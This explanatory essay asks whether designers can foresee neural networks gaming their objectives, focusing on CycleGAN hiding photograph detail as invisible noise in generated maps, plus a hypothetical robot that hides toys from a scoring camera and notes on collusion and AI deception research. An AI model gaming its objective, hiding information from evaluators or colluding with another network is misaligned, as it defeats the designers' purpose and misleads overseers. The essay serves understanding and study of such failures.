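# Unintended cheating by neural networks: can designers foresee it?

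## Objectives, shortcuts and what it means to foresee one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its designers choose a number to measure how well the network performs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network to improve that number. Sometimes training improves the number in a way the designers did not intend, without getting the network to do the task. People often call this cheating, but the word is loose because the network might not break any written rule or have anything like a motive.

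*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, most told by the researchers involved. One concerns CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learned to hide aerial photographs in faint noise inside the street maps it drew, though nobody had asked for this. It is harder to say whether anyone could have foreseen it. The answer depends on what training does, what counts as deception, and how exact a prediction must be to count as foresight.

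### What training changes

A network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine the output it gives for any input. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. Where lower is better, researchers usually call it a loss. Write θ for the weights and L(θ) for the loss. One step of training is then

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and η is a small step size. Each step therefore moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

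Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of a loss. The system tries actions, a program assigns points, and the updates make actions that led to high totals more likely. Evolutionary methods don't use a gradient. They copy the candidates with the best fitness scores, change the copies at random, and discard the other candidates.

The designers' purpose appears nowhere in these procedures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that training optimises the reward actually implemented, "not the intent imagined by the designer". This can do harm because the objective is seldom the same as the purpose. Most objectives are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designers want. Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why proxies are hard to avoid. Some goals are reached too rarely to learn from. A beginner at the dungeon game *NetHack* will practically never win, so a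 reward for winning alone teaches it nothing. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone of voice, are hard to put into numbers at all. The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Designers choose the objective, but training determines the network's learned strategy for meeting it. Designers often cannot read that strategy from the finished weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such strategies as spread over billions of computations and inscrutable to the company's own developers. Its researchers set out to show that their model Claude writes rhyming verse without planning ahead, but found that it picks candidate rhymes before it begins the line. When they suppressed the internal signal for "rabbit",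 the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The example involves no cheating, but it shows that people with full access to a system can guess wrongly about how it does an ordinary task.

### A robot that tidies

Suppose a company wants a robot that tidies a child's room by putting the toys in the toy chest. A ceiling camera photographs the room at the end of each two-minute session. Because the photograph is easy to check, the engineers use it to score the robot, giving one point for every toy that has disappeared from view. Ten toys lie on the floor. Carrying a toy to the chest takes forty seconds and pushing one under the sofa takes five, so in two minutes the robot can earn three points by carrying toys or all ten by pushing them.

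Early in training the robot moves almost at random, and its arm occasionally knocks a toy under the sofa, which raises the total by one. The next update makes that movement slightly more likely. Over thousands of sessions the movement becomes routine, and the robot doesn't need a plan to hide toys for this to happen.

The robot's routine is a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking, though usage varies. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for gaming during training and separately studies how finished models game task instructions.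 The points in the example are a dangerous proxy because going from three to ten takes the number of toys in the chest from three to zero. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable only if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward.

The camera robot's fault lies in its score, which gave points for toys it couldn't see, and the remedy is to reward something else. Suppose the engineers instead deduct a point for every toy left loose anywhere in the flat, including under furniture, and train the robot in a simulated flat to save time. A bug in the simulator lets a toy pressed hard into one corner pass through the wall and drop out of the simulated world. The robot learns to press toys into that corner. The score is now reasonable, and the fault lies in the simulator.

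The two forms overlap. The engineers could mend the wall or deduct points for missing toys, and their choice largely decides which label the episode gets. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary necessarily fuzzy, because the reward and the constraints of the environment specify the task together. The problem also occurs outside simulators. Krakovna and colleagues trace such cases to a false assumption about the world in which the system acts, and add that most of these assumptions concern details that never occurred to the designer. In a real flat, the equivalent of the leaky wall might be an open balcony door. A human cleaner knows without being told that moving toys onto the balcony does not count, but the robot has only the constraints that somebody built in.

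A strategy can surprise its designers without being a cheat. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that broke with the conventions of expert play and helped it win the game. Its designers wanted it to win, so they were delighted. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the exploitation of loopholes on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that there is no objective test for telling the two ends apart. That judgement requires knowing what the designers wanted, which is one reason to establish what they expected in each case.

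### Three senses of deception

The owner comes home, sees a bare floor and believes the toys are in the chest. Someone who says the robot deceived the owner could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that an observer ended up with a false belief. Establishing it requires comparing the belief with the facts, for example by asking the owner where the toys are and then moving the sofa to check. A smeared camera lens could also mislead the engineers, so showing that the belief is false doesn't show what caused it.

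A stronger claim is that training favoured the behaviour because it misleads an evaluator. This is deception in the functional sense, which does not require a mind. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the examples of a stick insect, whose body fools predators without any decision by the insect, and a type of network that is rewarded in training for producing images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, also define deception functionally, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs or goals.

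The evidence for functional deception has to be causal. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, list three observable signs: the misleading signal becomes more likely as the reward for it increases, it recurs in similar situations, and interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. For the robot, the obvious intervention is to put a second camera under the sofa and train it again. If the pushing dies out once it is no longer rewarded, the blind spot was sustaining it.

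Chen and colleagues, however, define deception more broadly than this. They allow the reward function itself to be deceived, which makes "deception" nearly synonymous with specification gaming. A variant of the robot example shows why the two should be kept apart. If the robot gets a point each time a toy enters the chest, it may learn to empty the chest and refill it repeatedly. This is gaming because it defeats the purpose of the score, but it creates no false picture, since the tally is accurate and anyone who looks can see what the robot is doing.

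The strongest claim is that the system intends to mislead, meaning that it acts because of the belief its action will produce in someone else. A record of even striking behaviour cannot show this. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to influence what its owner believes, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter can test this by varying what the owner appears to believe and watching whether the dog adjusts. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

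The same test would work for the robot. The owner would look under the sofa in full view of the robot, without changing its score. If the robot keeps pushing toys there, a trained reflex is enough to explain this. If it switches to a hiding place the owner has not checked, and does so across many arrangements it never met in training, that would be some evidence of something like intention. Smith and colleagues think the corresponding question about present language models is difficult at best and may have no determinate answer.

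Part of the difficulty is philosophical. Park and colleagues point out that on some theories of mind a sufficiently complex pattern of behaviour already amounts to having beliefs and goals, while other theories also require internal representations of a particular kind. There is also a difficulty of method. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI systems with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers noted down their animals' most impressive feats without checking how often they would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it. Summerfield and colleagues therefore ask researchers to use control conditions, to state a null hypothesis (the duller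 explanation that an experiment has to rule out, such as the five-second push in the case of a robot that hides toys) and to be careful with words such as "wants" and "knows".

### Levels of foresight

The claim that designers "should have seen it coming" can also mean several things, because a designer may foresee the kind of failure, its mechanism, or the exact instance.

| Level | What the robot's designer predicts | What the prediction takes |
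|---|---|---|
| Kind | Training will find some way to score without tidying | Acquaintance with earlier cases |
| Mechanism | Toys out of the camera's sight count as tidied, so the robot will move toys out of sight | Comparing the score with the purpose, and looking for states that satisfy only the score |
| Instance | This robot will sweep the toys under the left end of the sofa with its forearm | Usually, training the robot and watching it |

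Foresight of the kind is now common. Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers expect most reward functions to contain loopholes, and they advise treating a new objective as untrusted even after extensive testing. This prediction is nearly always right because it is so general. It gives designers a reason to watch the robot as well as its score, but no reason to look under the sofa in particular. A designer who foresees the mechanism knows to look there and can install the second camera before training begins. Foreseeing the instance as well would add little, since one camera covers both ends of the sofa.

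A designer can even create a gap between the proxy and the true goal deliberately. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this in a simulated cleaning task, where the gap is known from the start and a remedy's effect on it can be measured exactly. The paper contrasts its approach with most published cases, which people catalogued after discovering that a system was using a shortcut. Collecting cases this way skews the record, because loopholes that engineers quickly spot and close go unrecorded. The published cases therefore cannot show how often designers fail to foresee a shortcut.

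Saying that nobody predicted a behaviour is also different from saying that nobody could have. A single document that predicted the behaviour before it appeared refutes the first claim. The lack of such a document is only weak evidence for it, because designers who don't mention a behaviour may have expected it, thought it too minor to report, or never looked for it. The second claim is about what the knowledge and methods of the time allowed. Refuting it requires showing that the behaviour could have been predicted from a published precedent in a similar system, a short calculation from known facts, or a test that was practical to run at the time.

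The robot's two failures differ on this point. Perhaps no engineer thought of the sofa, but any of them could have, since the floor plan shows what the camera cannot see and comparing five seconds with forty takes only simple arithmetic. If the bug behind the hole in the simulated wall was deep in someone else's software, the engineers could have expected trouble of that kind but had no practical way to identify the mechanism before the robot found it. Hindsight obscures this difference, because any failure seems easy to predict once it is known. The best protection is to admit only evidence that predates the discovery.

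Three questions therefore need separate answers for any documented case: what the designers expected, what they could have known beforehand, and how the behaviour was discovered. The third answer helps with the other two. The robot's score of ten out of ten would have looked like success, and the engineers might have learned the truth from a customer who moved the furniture. If a glance under the sofa was enough to expose the trick, a glance before the product went on sale would have been enough too, and it is hard to argue that nobody could have known. That argument is much stronger if exposing the trick took months of work with instruments that did not exist when the designers began.

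## How CycleGAN hid photographs inside maps

CycleGAN is a method for translating images from one style to another. Zhu, Park and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it as a general-purpose tool in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). They used it to turn horses into zebras, paintings into photographs and summer scenes into winter ones. One of their many test sets paired aerial photographs with street maps. The method remains in use. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) describes it as a way to translate medical images when matched examples are lacking, and *CycleDiff* (2025) builds its central idea into diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

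### Two generators and two discriminators

Earlier image-translation systems learned from matched pairs, such as a photograph of a street and a map of the same street. Such pairs are often expensive to collect, and sometimes impossible. For example, no one photographed the scenes Monet painted as he painted them. CycleGAN needs only two separate collections, here photographs and maps, with no record of which photograph goes with which map.

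CycleGAN contains four networks. One generator, G, turns photographs into maps, and the other, F, turns maps into photographs. (Later papers sometimes swap these letters.) Each generator is trained against a network called a discriminator. The map discriminator, D_Y, receives both real maps and maps drawn by G, and scores each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be real. The photo discriminator, D_X, does the same for photographs.

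Writing x for a photograph, y for a real map and E for an average over the training images, the adversarial loss for maps is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

Training adjusts D_Y to raise this quantity and G to lower it. If D_Y scores real maps 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the total is about −0.2. If G improves until D_Y can't distinguish them and scores everything 0.5, the total falls to about −1.4. Zhu and colleagues found that training was more stable with squared errors, so in practice they trained G to lower (D_Y(G(x)) − 1)², which is zero when D_Y scores the generated map 1. A matching loss applies to F and D_X.

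These losses make the output look like a map, but they don't require it to show the place in the photograph. G could turn every photograph of Brooklyn into a convincing map of Queens. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could assign outputs to inputs in any order and still match the overall look of the collection. When they trained with adversarial losses alone, the generator often produced the same image whatever the input.

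Their remedy was the cycle-consistency loss, which they explain by analogy with language. A sentence translated from English to French and back again should come out as it went in. The loss applies this to images in both directions:

L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean that the program subtracts the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the sizes of the differences. The first term covers the trip from photograph to map and back, and the other covers the trip from map to photograph and back. The full objective is

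L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ L_cyc

The weight λ sets how much reconstruction matters compared with realism, and Zhu and colleagues used λ = 10 in all their experiments. When they removed either the adversarial losses or the cycle loss, the results on a set of street scenes were much worse.

CycleGAN worked fairly well on maps. Zhu and colleagues showed people a real image beside a generated one and asked them to pick the real one. People mistook CycleGAN's maps for real ones in about 23% of trials and its photographs in about 27%. If the generated images were indistinguishable from real ones, the rate would be 50%. Rival methods that also learned without paired images rarely reached 2%.

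### What a plain map leaves out

The problem arises in the cycle that starts with a photograph. Two aerial photographs of the same block might differ only in whether one roof is dark or pale. Both have the same correct map, because a street map draws every building in the same grey, so the mapping from photographs to maps is many-to-one. If G draws that map correctly both times, F has to return two different photographs from identical inputs.

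If a dark roof and a pale roof have identical maps, no amount of training can make F recover both. Suppose the dark roof has a brightness of 0.2 and the pale one 0.8, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If F always outputs 0.5, it is wrong by 0.3 for each roof. If it always outputs 0.2, it is right for the dark roof and wrong by 0.6 for the pale one, so the average error is still 0.3. No other output gives a lower average.

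G could draw the grey shape brighter by 0.01 when the roof is pale. The two maps would look the same to a person, and might look the same to the discriminator, but F would receive different numbers and could learn to paint a different roof for each. The error could then fall to zero. This is the simplest case of the steganographic shortcut, in which G hides one bit of information about one roof in the map.

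The weight λ = 10 makes the reward for hiding the photograph in the map large. As a rough illustration, suppose the cycle loss is averaged over all the pixels. A reconstruction that is off by a tenth of the brightness range then adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the loss. In the squared-error version, a map that the discriminator rejects outright also adds 1 to G's loss, so the objective penalises lost roof detail about as heavily as an unconvincing map.

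The opposite cycle, which starts from a real map, creates no such conflict. F can add any roof, and G only has to discard it to recover the map.

Zhu and colleagues wanted G and F to be inverses of each other, with exactly one map for each photograph and one photograph for each map. This is impossible for aerial photographs if two maps that depict the same thing count as the same map. But a computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and an enormous number of different lists look like the same map. Each photograph can therefore be matched to its own list, even when several photographs share a street layout. The cycle-consistency loss compares numbers, so such a match satisfies it.

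### The dots on the roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler showed in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) that training had produced such a match. They trained a CycleGAN for 500 epochs, or full passes through the data, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Then they gave it a photograph it had not been trained on and compared three images: the photograph, the map that G generated from it, and the photograph that F reconstructed from the map.

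The restored photograph was almost identical to the original, as Zhu and colleagues had also observed with their own reconstructions. Chu and colleagues looked at the map in between. One white roof in the original had a pattern of black dots. That area was solid grey in the map, yet the dots reappeared in the right places in the restored photograph. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with networks trained on other kinds of images.

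Because the photograph was new to the network, F could not have memorised it. The detail had to be in the map, so the researchers processed the map with adaptive histogram equalisation, which exaggerates each pixel's contrast with its neighbours. This revealed a fine texture in regions that had looked blank. A genuine map processed the same way did not have this texture.

To test whether F was using the texture or whether it was only a harmless flaw in G's maps, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the restored photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. They varied the noise's strength and its smoothness, meaning how closely the values of neighbouring pixels rose and fell together.

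With fine-grained noise, the damage was already close to its maximum at a strength of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. When the noise was smoothed so that it varied over two pixels or more, the damage quickly fell to its minimum. F was therefore relying on tiny differences between adjacent pixels, and broad changes of shade hardly affected it. This fits the JPEG test, in which saving the generated map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG shrinks files partly by discarding fine variation that people barely see.

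Corrupting a hidden message shows that F depends on it, but inserting one gives better evidence of how the code works. Chu and colleagues took an aerial photograph with a grass field and made two copies, each with a tree edited into a different spot. They ran all three versions through G, then subtracted the map of the empty field from the other two to isolate the change each tree had caused. They added both changes to the map of the empty field and gave the result to F. The photograph F produced contained both trees, with no unexpected flaws, although G had never processed a photograph with both trees.

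In mathematical terms, F behaved almost linearly for these small changes:

F(G(x) + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ F(G(x)) + (effect of Δ₁) + (effect of Δ₂)

They also scaled one of the changes up and down and found that its effect on the restored photograph was roughly proportional.

The code is more complicated than a tiny copy of the photograph laid over the map. Adding one tree to the photograph altered the map well beyond the tree's location, so the network had spread the information about it over a wide area. When Chu and colleagues added the same change to the map of a completely different scene, a tree did not always appear, and the result sometimes contained visible flaws. What F produces from a change depends on the rest of the map, so the code has no fixed symbol for "tree" that works everywhere.

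### Training as an adversarial attack

Chu and colleagues use adversarial examples to explain why training arrived at such an elaborate method. These are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a network produce a wrong output. In the best-known cases, a faint pattern added to a picture makes a classifier label it as something else entirely.

They tried a similar attack on F. They chose a target photograph x* and an unrelated map y₀, then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of the map until F turned it into the target:

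y* = the map y, starting from y₀, that minimises ‖F(y) − x*‖

Adding a faint signal to virtually any map was enough to make F output the chosen photograph, and the altered map looked the same as the original. A map of one neighbourhood could thus yield an aerial photograph of another.

Ordinary training does something closely related. An attacker computes how e, the difference between the restored photograph and the original, changes with each pixel of the map (∂e/∂y), and adjusts the pixels accordingly. The training procedure computes the same ∂e/∂y but passes it back one step further, to the weights of G, so that the pixels of the next map G draws shift in roughly that direction. Training therefore produces a network that makes the attacker's kind of edit to every map it draws, not just one. On this reading, training with the cycle-consistency loss amounts to thousands of adversarial attacks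 on F, carried out through G.

In a normal attack the victim network stays fixed, but here training adjusts both the attacker and the victim, F, to reduce the same error. Chu and colleagues found that as training went on, a smaller signal was enough to make F produce a chosen photograph. F had grown more sensitive to faint patterns, which they describe as a degree of cooperation. Dharna and colleagues present the case as a surprising example of collusion, alongside a system in which one agent set tasks for two others and learned to give its partner trivial tasks and the partner's rival impossible ones.

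The comparison does not show whether F's sensitivity or the code came first. F may have been easy to attack from the start, as many image networks are, and training could have built the code on that weakness. G and F could also have developed the code together, with F becoming extremely sensitive as it learned to read the code. The shrinking signal shows that this second process took place, but it does not rule out the first, and the two probably reinforced each other. Neither process required planning, because at each step a slightly more informative pattern in the map lowered the loss.

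### How much a map can hold

Dharna and colleagues write that it is physically impossible to fit all the details of a high-resolution photograph into the flat colours of a map. That is true if the colours really are flat. The illustrative estimate below shows how much room there is when the colours vary.

A 256 × 256 colour image has 65,536 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 196,608 values in total. Suppose G can leave each value unchanged, raise it by one level out of 256 or lower it by one level without anyone seeing the difference. Each value can then carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the whole map has room for 196,608 × log₂ 3 ≈ 312,000 bits, or about 39 kilobytes.

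The sizes for the JPEG copies below rest on common rules of thumb for that format.

| What has to fit | Bits per pixel | Size at 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed colour photograph | 24 | 197 kB |
| **Room in the map at three levels per value** | **4.75** | **39 kB** |
| JPEG copy usually indistinguishable from the original | 1.5–2 | 12–16 kB |
| JPEG copy of good to very good quality | 0.5–0.75 | 4–6 kB |

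The map can hold more than twice the data needed for an excellent copy of the photograph. Even if only a third of the values were usable, it could still hold about 13 kilobytes. A perfect copy would generally not fit, but the restored photographs were only nearly identical to the originals, and F can already get the positions of the roads and buildings from the visible part of the map.

The real figure could be higher, because G passes F unrounded numbers during training and the code is therefore not limited to whole brightness levels. It could also be lower, since F is a trained network rather than an ideal decoder and has to separate the message from the map's own lines and edges. Chu and colleagues did not measure how many bits the code carries, so the estimate shows only that the map had ample space for it.

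Baluja (2017), in *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, deliberately trained one network to hide a full-size colour picture inside another of the same size, and a second network to recover it. The two networks learned together, as G and F do, but hiding was their stated task. They worked well on natural images from many sources.

### In what sense it was deception

Chu and colleagues' work appeared at a workshop called Machine Deception at the NIPS conference in December 2017. The organisers' outline (NeurIPS, *Machine Deception*) defines the subject as the capacity of machine learning systems to get people or other machines to accept false information, which would include one network misleading another. An early abstract, Chu and Zhmoginov's *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), puts "hide" in quotation marks. The full paper does the same and later says that the model "learns to cheat",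 but it never calls this deception.

The maps are deceptive in the weakest sense, which is that they can leave someone with a false belief. The contrast test shows that anyone who takes the grey roof for a blank area is mistaken. A more serious mistake would be to treat a nearly perfect reconstructed photograph as evidence that the visible map captures the scene well, because most of the information used in the reconstruction comes from the part of the map that nobody can see.

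For the behaviour to be functional deception, training must also have favoured it because it gives some evaluator a false picture. The cycle-consistency loss was not misled, because it compared the restored photograph with the original and the two did match. The map discriminator is more likely to have been misled. A conspicuous code would have made G's maps easy to reject, so training would have favoured a faint one. Zhu and colleagues' tests on street scenes support this, because images generated without the adversarial losses no longer resembled the target style at all.

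The case is not clear-cut, however. Designers build every generator of this kind to deceive its discriminator, and Smith and colleagues give this as an example of functional deception. A second pressure also kept the code faint. On the trip from map to photograph and back, G has to reproduce a real map pixel by pixel, and adding heavy patterns would raise the error there too. Chu and colleagues did not separate these two pressures. They also did not explain why the discriminator failed to learn to spot the texture, although it received exact pixel values and the contrast test shows that a difference existed.

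No person scored the images during training, so whether a human could see the code had no effect on the loss. The code is invisible to us because a signal faint enough to pass the discriminator and the pixel comparison happens to be too faint for human eyes. The experiments give no reason to think G intended to hide anything, since the gradient passing through F is enough to explain what G learned.

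### How the press told it

Clark (2017) first covered the finding in *Generative steganography, automated data fuzzing with imgaug*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, calling it "accidental steganography" and not mentioning cheating. The story became famous on 31 December 2018, when the technology site TechCrunch ran an article by Devin Coldewey with a headline about a "clever AI" that had hidden data from its creators "to cheat at its appointed task".

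Coldewey argued nearly the opposite of what the headline suggested. In the passages that UnHerd (2019) reprinted, Coldewey wrote that the machine was "not smart enough to do the actual difficult job" and had found a way round it, although the story could easily be read as a sign of machines getting smarter. Coldewey added that computers do exactly what people ask of them. UnHerd went further, arguing that the computer had not cheated at all, that the process was essentially mindless trial and error, and that when a machine finds a loophole in its instructions, the people who wrote them are entirely to blame.

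UnHerd attributes to Coldewey the view that there was no cheating, but the passage it quotes says that the machine "found a way to cheat". The two writers agree about the mechanism and disagree only about whether to call it cheating. Readers of Hackaday's *Cheating AI Caught Hiding Data Using Steganography* (2019) had the same argument, and one objected that CycleGAN had simply done what it was designed to do. That reader is right if cheating means breaking a rule, because no term in the objective forbids a hidden code. But the word also can mean meeting a requirement in a way that defeats its purpose, and in that sense CycleGAN cheated. Zhu and colleagues added the cycle-consistency loss so that each map would correspond meaningfully to its photograph, and a hidden code satisfies the loss without that correspondence. Chu and colleagues concluded that the objective may be "too easy" and that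 later versions might need a more sophisticated loss, which other researchers later tried to develop.

Both articles also get part of the technical story wrong. What Coldewey calls a "difficult job" was impossible for the roof dots, because a plain grey shape doesn't show where they were. The network did not fail at the rest of its task, however. Chu and colleagues say that CycleGAN still learns to translate between the two kinds of image, and the generated photographs that fooled people in a quarter of Zhu and colleagues' trials were made from real maps, which contain no hidden code. UnHerd describes a system that generates a vast number of candidate solutions and discards the failures, which is closer to an evolutionary method than to CycleGAN, whose training adjusts the weights in a calculated direction. It also presents the reverse translation as something the researchers tried afterwards,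 but this was part of training from the beginning, and without it there would have been no reason for a code to develop.

The most persistent error concerns the purpose of the work. TechCrunch reported that the researchers meant to speed up and improve the making of Google's maps from satellite images, and Hackaday wrote of an experiment at Google that "went wrong". Zhu and colleagues at Berkeley designed CycleGAN for image translation in general, and maps were one test among many. They took 1,096 training images of New York City and its surroundings from Google Maps because the correct map for each photograph was already known, so they could check the results. A company that wanted to produce maps this way would already own matched pairs of photographs and maps, which CycleGAN was invented to do without. Chu and colleagues then trained their own copy to study how it behaved. The confusion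 is understandable, since two of them worked at Google and the pictures came from Google Maps, but their paper describes no mapping product and no failed experiment. They found the code by comparing a photograph, a map and a reconstruction, and asking how the dots had got back onto the roof.

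## Whether the hidden code could have been foreseen in 2017

The recorded surprise at CycleGAN's hidden code came from the researchers who discovered it, although people usually tell the story as one of an AI surprising its creators. Jun-Yan Zhu, Taesung Park, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros designed the network and posted the first version of their paper in March 2017. A separate group, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler, discovered the code. When Chu and colleagues introduce the roof dots as "a curious observation", they are reporting their own reaction, which doesn't show what the four designers had expected.

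In their call for contributions, Dharna and colleagues asked for stories of AI acting "in a way that surprised its creators". They list the CycleGAN account as new to their collection and thank Chu by name, but the account includes no recollections from Chu or the designers. The designers' own paper is therefore the main evidence of what they expected.

### What the designers put on paper

Zhu and colleagues assumed that the two image collections are related, such as "two different renderings of the same underlying world". That suits horses and zebras, since photographs of the two hold about the same amount of detail. A street map holds far less detail than an aerial photograph, yet the researchers required a one-to-one match, or bijection, between every pair of collections.

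Zhu and colleagues also came close to describing the hidden code in technical terms. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into an intermediate code and learns to reproduce the input from that code. They observe that CycleGAN amounts to a pair of autoencoders in which the code is itself a picture in the other style. The street map is therefore a code for the photograph, and training will put into it whatever F needs to reconstruct the photograph. Engineers often force an autoencoder to summarise by making the code much smaller than the input, but CycleGAN's code is a full-size colour image, so its size doesn't force the network to summarise. But the designers made the comparison to relate their method to adversarial autoencoders, an earlier design in which a discriminator shapes the code.

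The CycleGAN paper notes in brackets that, strictly speaking, the generators would have to be partly random to match the full variety of a target collection of images. But the generators it defines take only an image as input, so F, which turns maps into aerial photographs, must produce the same roof each time it is given the same plain map.

The March version already includes a figure of reconstructed images, some of them aerial photographs, and a comment that the reconstructions "end up matching closely" to the inputs. In a section on reconstruction quality in the revised version, Zhu and colleagues write that the reconstructions were very close on both training and test images, "even in cases where one domain represents significantly more diverse information", and give maps and aerial photographs as their example. The word "even" suggests they knew that a map contains less information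 than a photograph and that this made a close reconstruction less likely. They do not explain why the reconstructions were close anyway, and they report the result alongside the other evidence that the method works.

"Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks" describes visible failures in its discussion of limitations but does not mention hidden information there. Attempts to turn dogs into cats barely changed the animal, and the horse-to-zebra network failed on a photograph of a person riding a horse because its training images showed nobody on horseback.

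Two of the visible failures are related to it, though. When the network turned street photographs into label maps, which are diagrams that colour each region as road, car, tree and so on, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. And when it turned Monet's paintings into photographs, it often made a daytime scene into a sunset. Zhu and colleagues explain that such a mapping "may be equally valid" under their losses. A consistent swap costs nothing, because the other generator can learn to swap back. For the paintings they added a further penalty, the identity mapping loss:

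L_identity = E[‖G(y) − y‖₁] + E[‖F(x) − x‖₁]

This discourages a generator from altering an image that is already in the target style. It would not have ruled out the hidden code, because it tests G only on real maps, where there is no photograph to hide. Still, the designers had already noted in writing that reversible translations can satisfy their objective even when they are unwanted.

One of the experiments by Zhu and colleagues may even contain signs of a hidden code. They trained variants on the street scenes with only one of the two cycles. Many different photographs share a label map, just as many aerial photographs share a street map. With only the cycle that starts from a photograph, the label maps were right for 1% of pixels, compared with 58% with both cycles and 53% with no cycle loss. A generator that has to pack a photograph into a label map, and never has to reproduce a real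 label map, could well end up this far off. Zhu and colleagues attributed the poor results of the one-cycle variants to unstable training and to collapse, especially in the direction whose cycle they had removed. Yet here the worst failure was in the direction whose cycle remained. Someone who already suspected a code would have had good reason to investigate this result, although training that broke down for some other reason could also give 1%.

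### An argument in five steps

Someone reasoning on paper in March 2017, before training anything, could have argued as follows.

1. Many aerial photographs share one correct map, so a plain map does not determine its photograph.
2. The cycle-consistency loss charges for every pixel of the photograph that F gets wrong, so extra information in the map lowers the loss.
3. The map has room for that information in differences too small to see.
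4. The discriminator will miss those differences, or will object too weakly to outweigh the gain.
5. Gradient descent can find a code that G writes and F reads, although nobody supplies one.

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, sharpens the opening of this argument. Write I(a; b) for the amount that knowing b reveals about a. Because F works only from the map,

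I(x; F(G(x))) ≤ I(x; G(x))

The reconstruction can't contain more information about the photograph x than the map does. Chu and colleagues applied this reasoning to a specific case when they traced the restored roof dots back to the map. Anyone who saw such details restored in a test photograph had the same proof that the map contained hidden information.

Proving that the hidden code exists requires looking at details, because a reconstruction can seem very close to the original when F has only predicted likely colors, such as grey for roofs and green for parks, in the places the map indicates. Zhu and colleagues may have attributed the resemblance to good predictions, or taken it as a sign that the cycle-consistency loss was working.

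Chu and colleagues write that the strategy of hiding a code "is not as surprising as it seems at first glance", because the mapping is many-to-one. More generally, they argue that a perfect one-to-one translation between two collections may be impossible if they differ in entropy, a measure of how much variety a collection contains.

That reasoning explains why the intended solution fails, but it doesn't predict the hidden code. A network given an impossible task can simply do it badly; F could have produced an average roof. To predict that the network would hide information, a designer also needed grounds for the later steps about room, detection and learning.

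### What was already in print

The designers could have taken the first two steps without consulting any literature. A street map visibly leaves out the colour of roofs, and they wrote the loss themselves. In preliminary experiments, they also tried replacing the pixel-by-pixel comparison with an adversarial loss between the original and the reconstruction, but dropped the idea because the results were no better. The paper reports no comparison of what each version would lead G to store in the map.

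It was also known that an image like the map could hold hidden data. Changing the last digits of pixel values is one of the oldest methods in digital steganography, and anyone familiar with it could have worked out that a map of this size has space for a compressed photograph of good quality.

Researchers had known since 2013 that networks can react strongly to patterns too faint for people to see, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained the effect with simple arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose one unit of a network adds up n input values, each multiplied by a weight of size m that may be positive or negative. Nudge every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative.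 All the nudges then push the same way, and the total changes by

ε × m × n

If a network sums 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, nudging each input by 0.01 in the direction that matches its weight's sign changes the sum by 1. Random nudges of the same size mostly cancel and typically change it by about 0.03. A faint pattern can therefore have a large effect on a network if it matches the weights, and CycleGAN's training adjusts both the pattern and the weights.

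By March 2017 two groups had also shown that networks trained by gradient descent can develop a private code. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016), Martín Abadi and David Andersen of Google trained one network to send short messages to another while a third tried to read them. The sender and receiver shared a secret key but started with no method of encryption. They learned one that left the third network doing little better than guessing.

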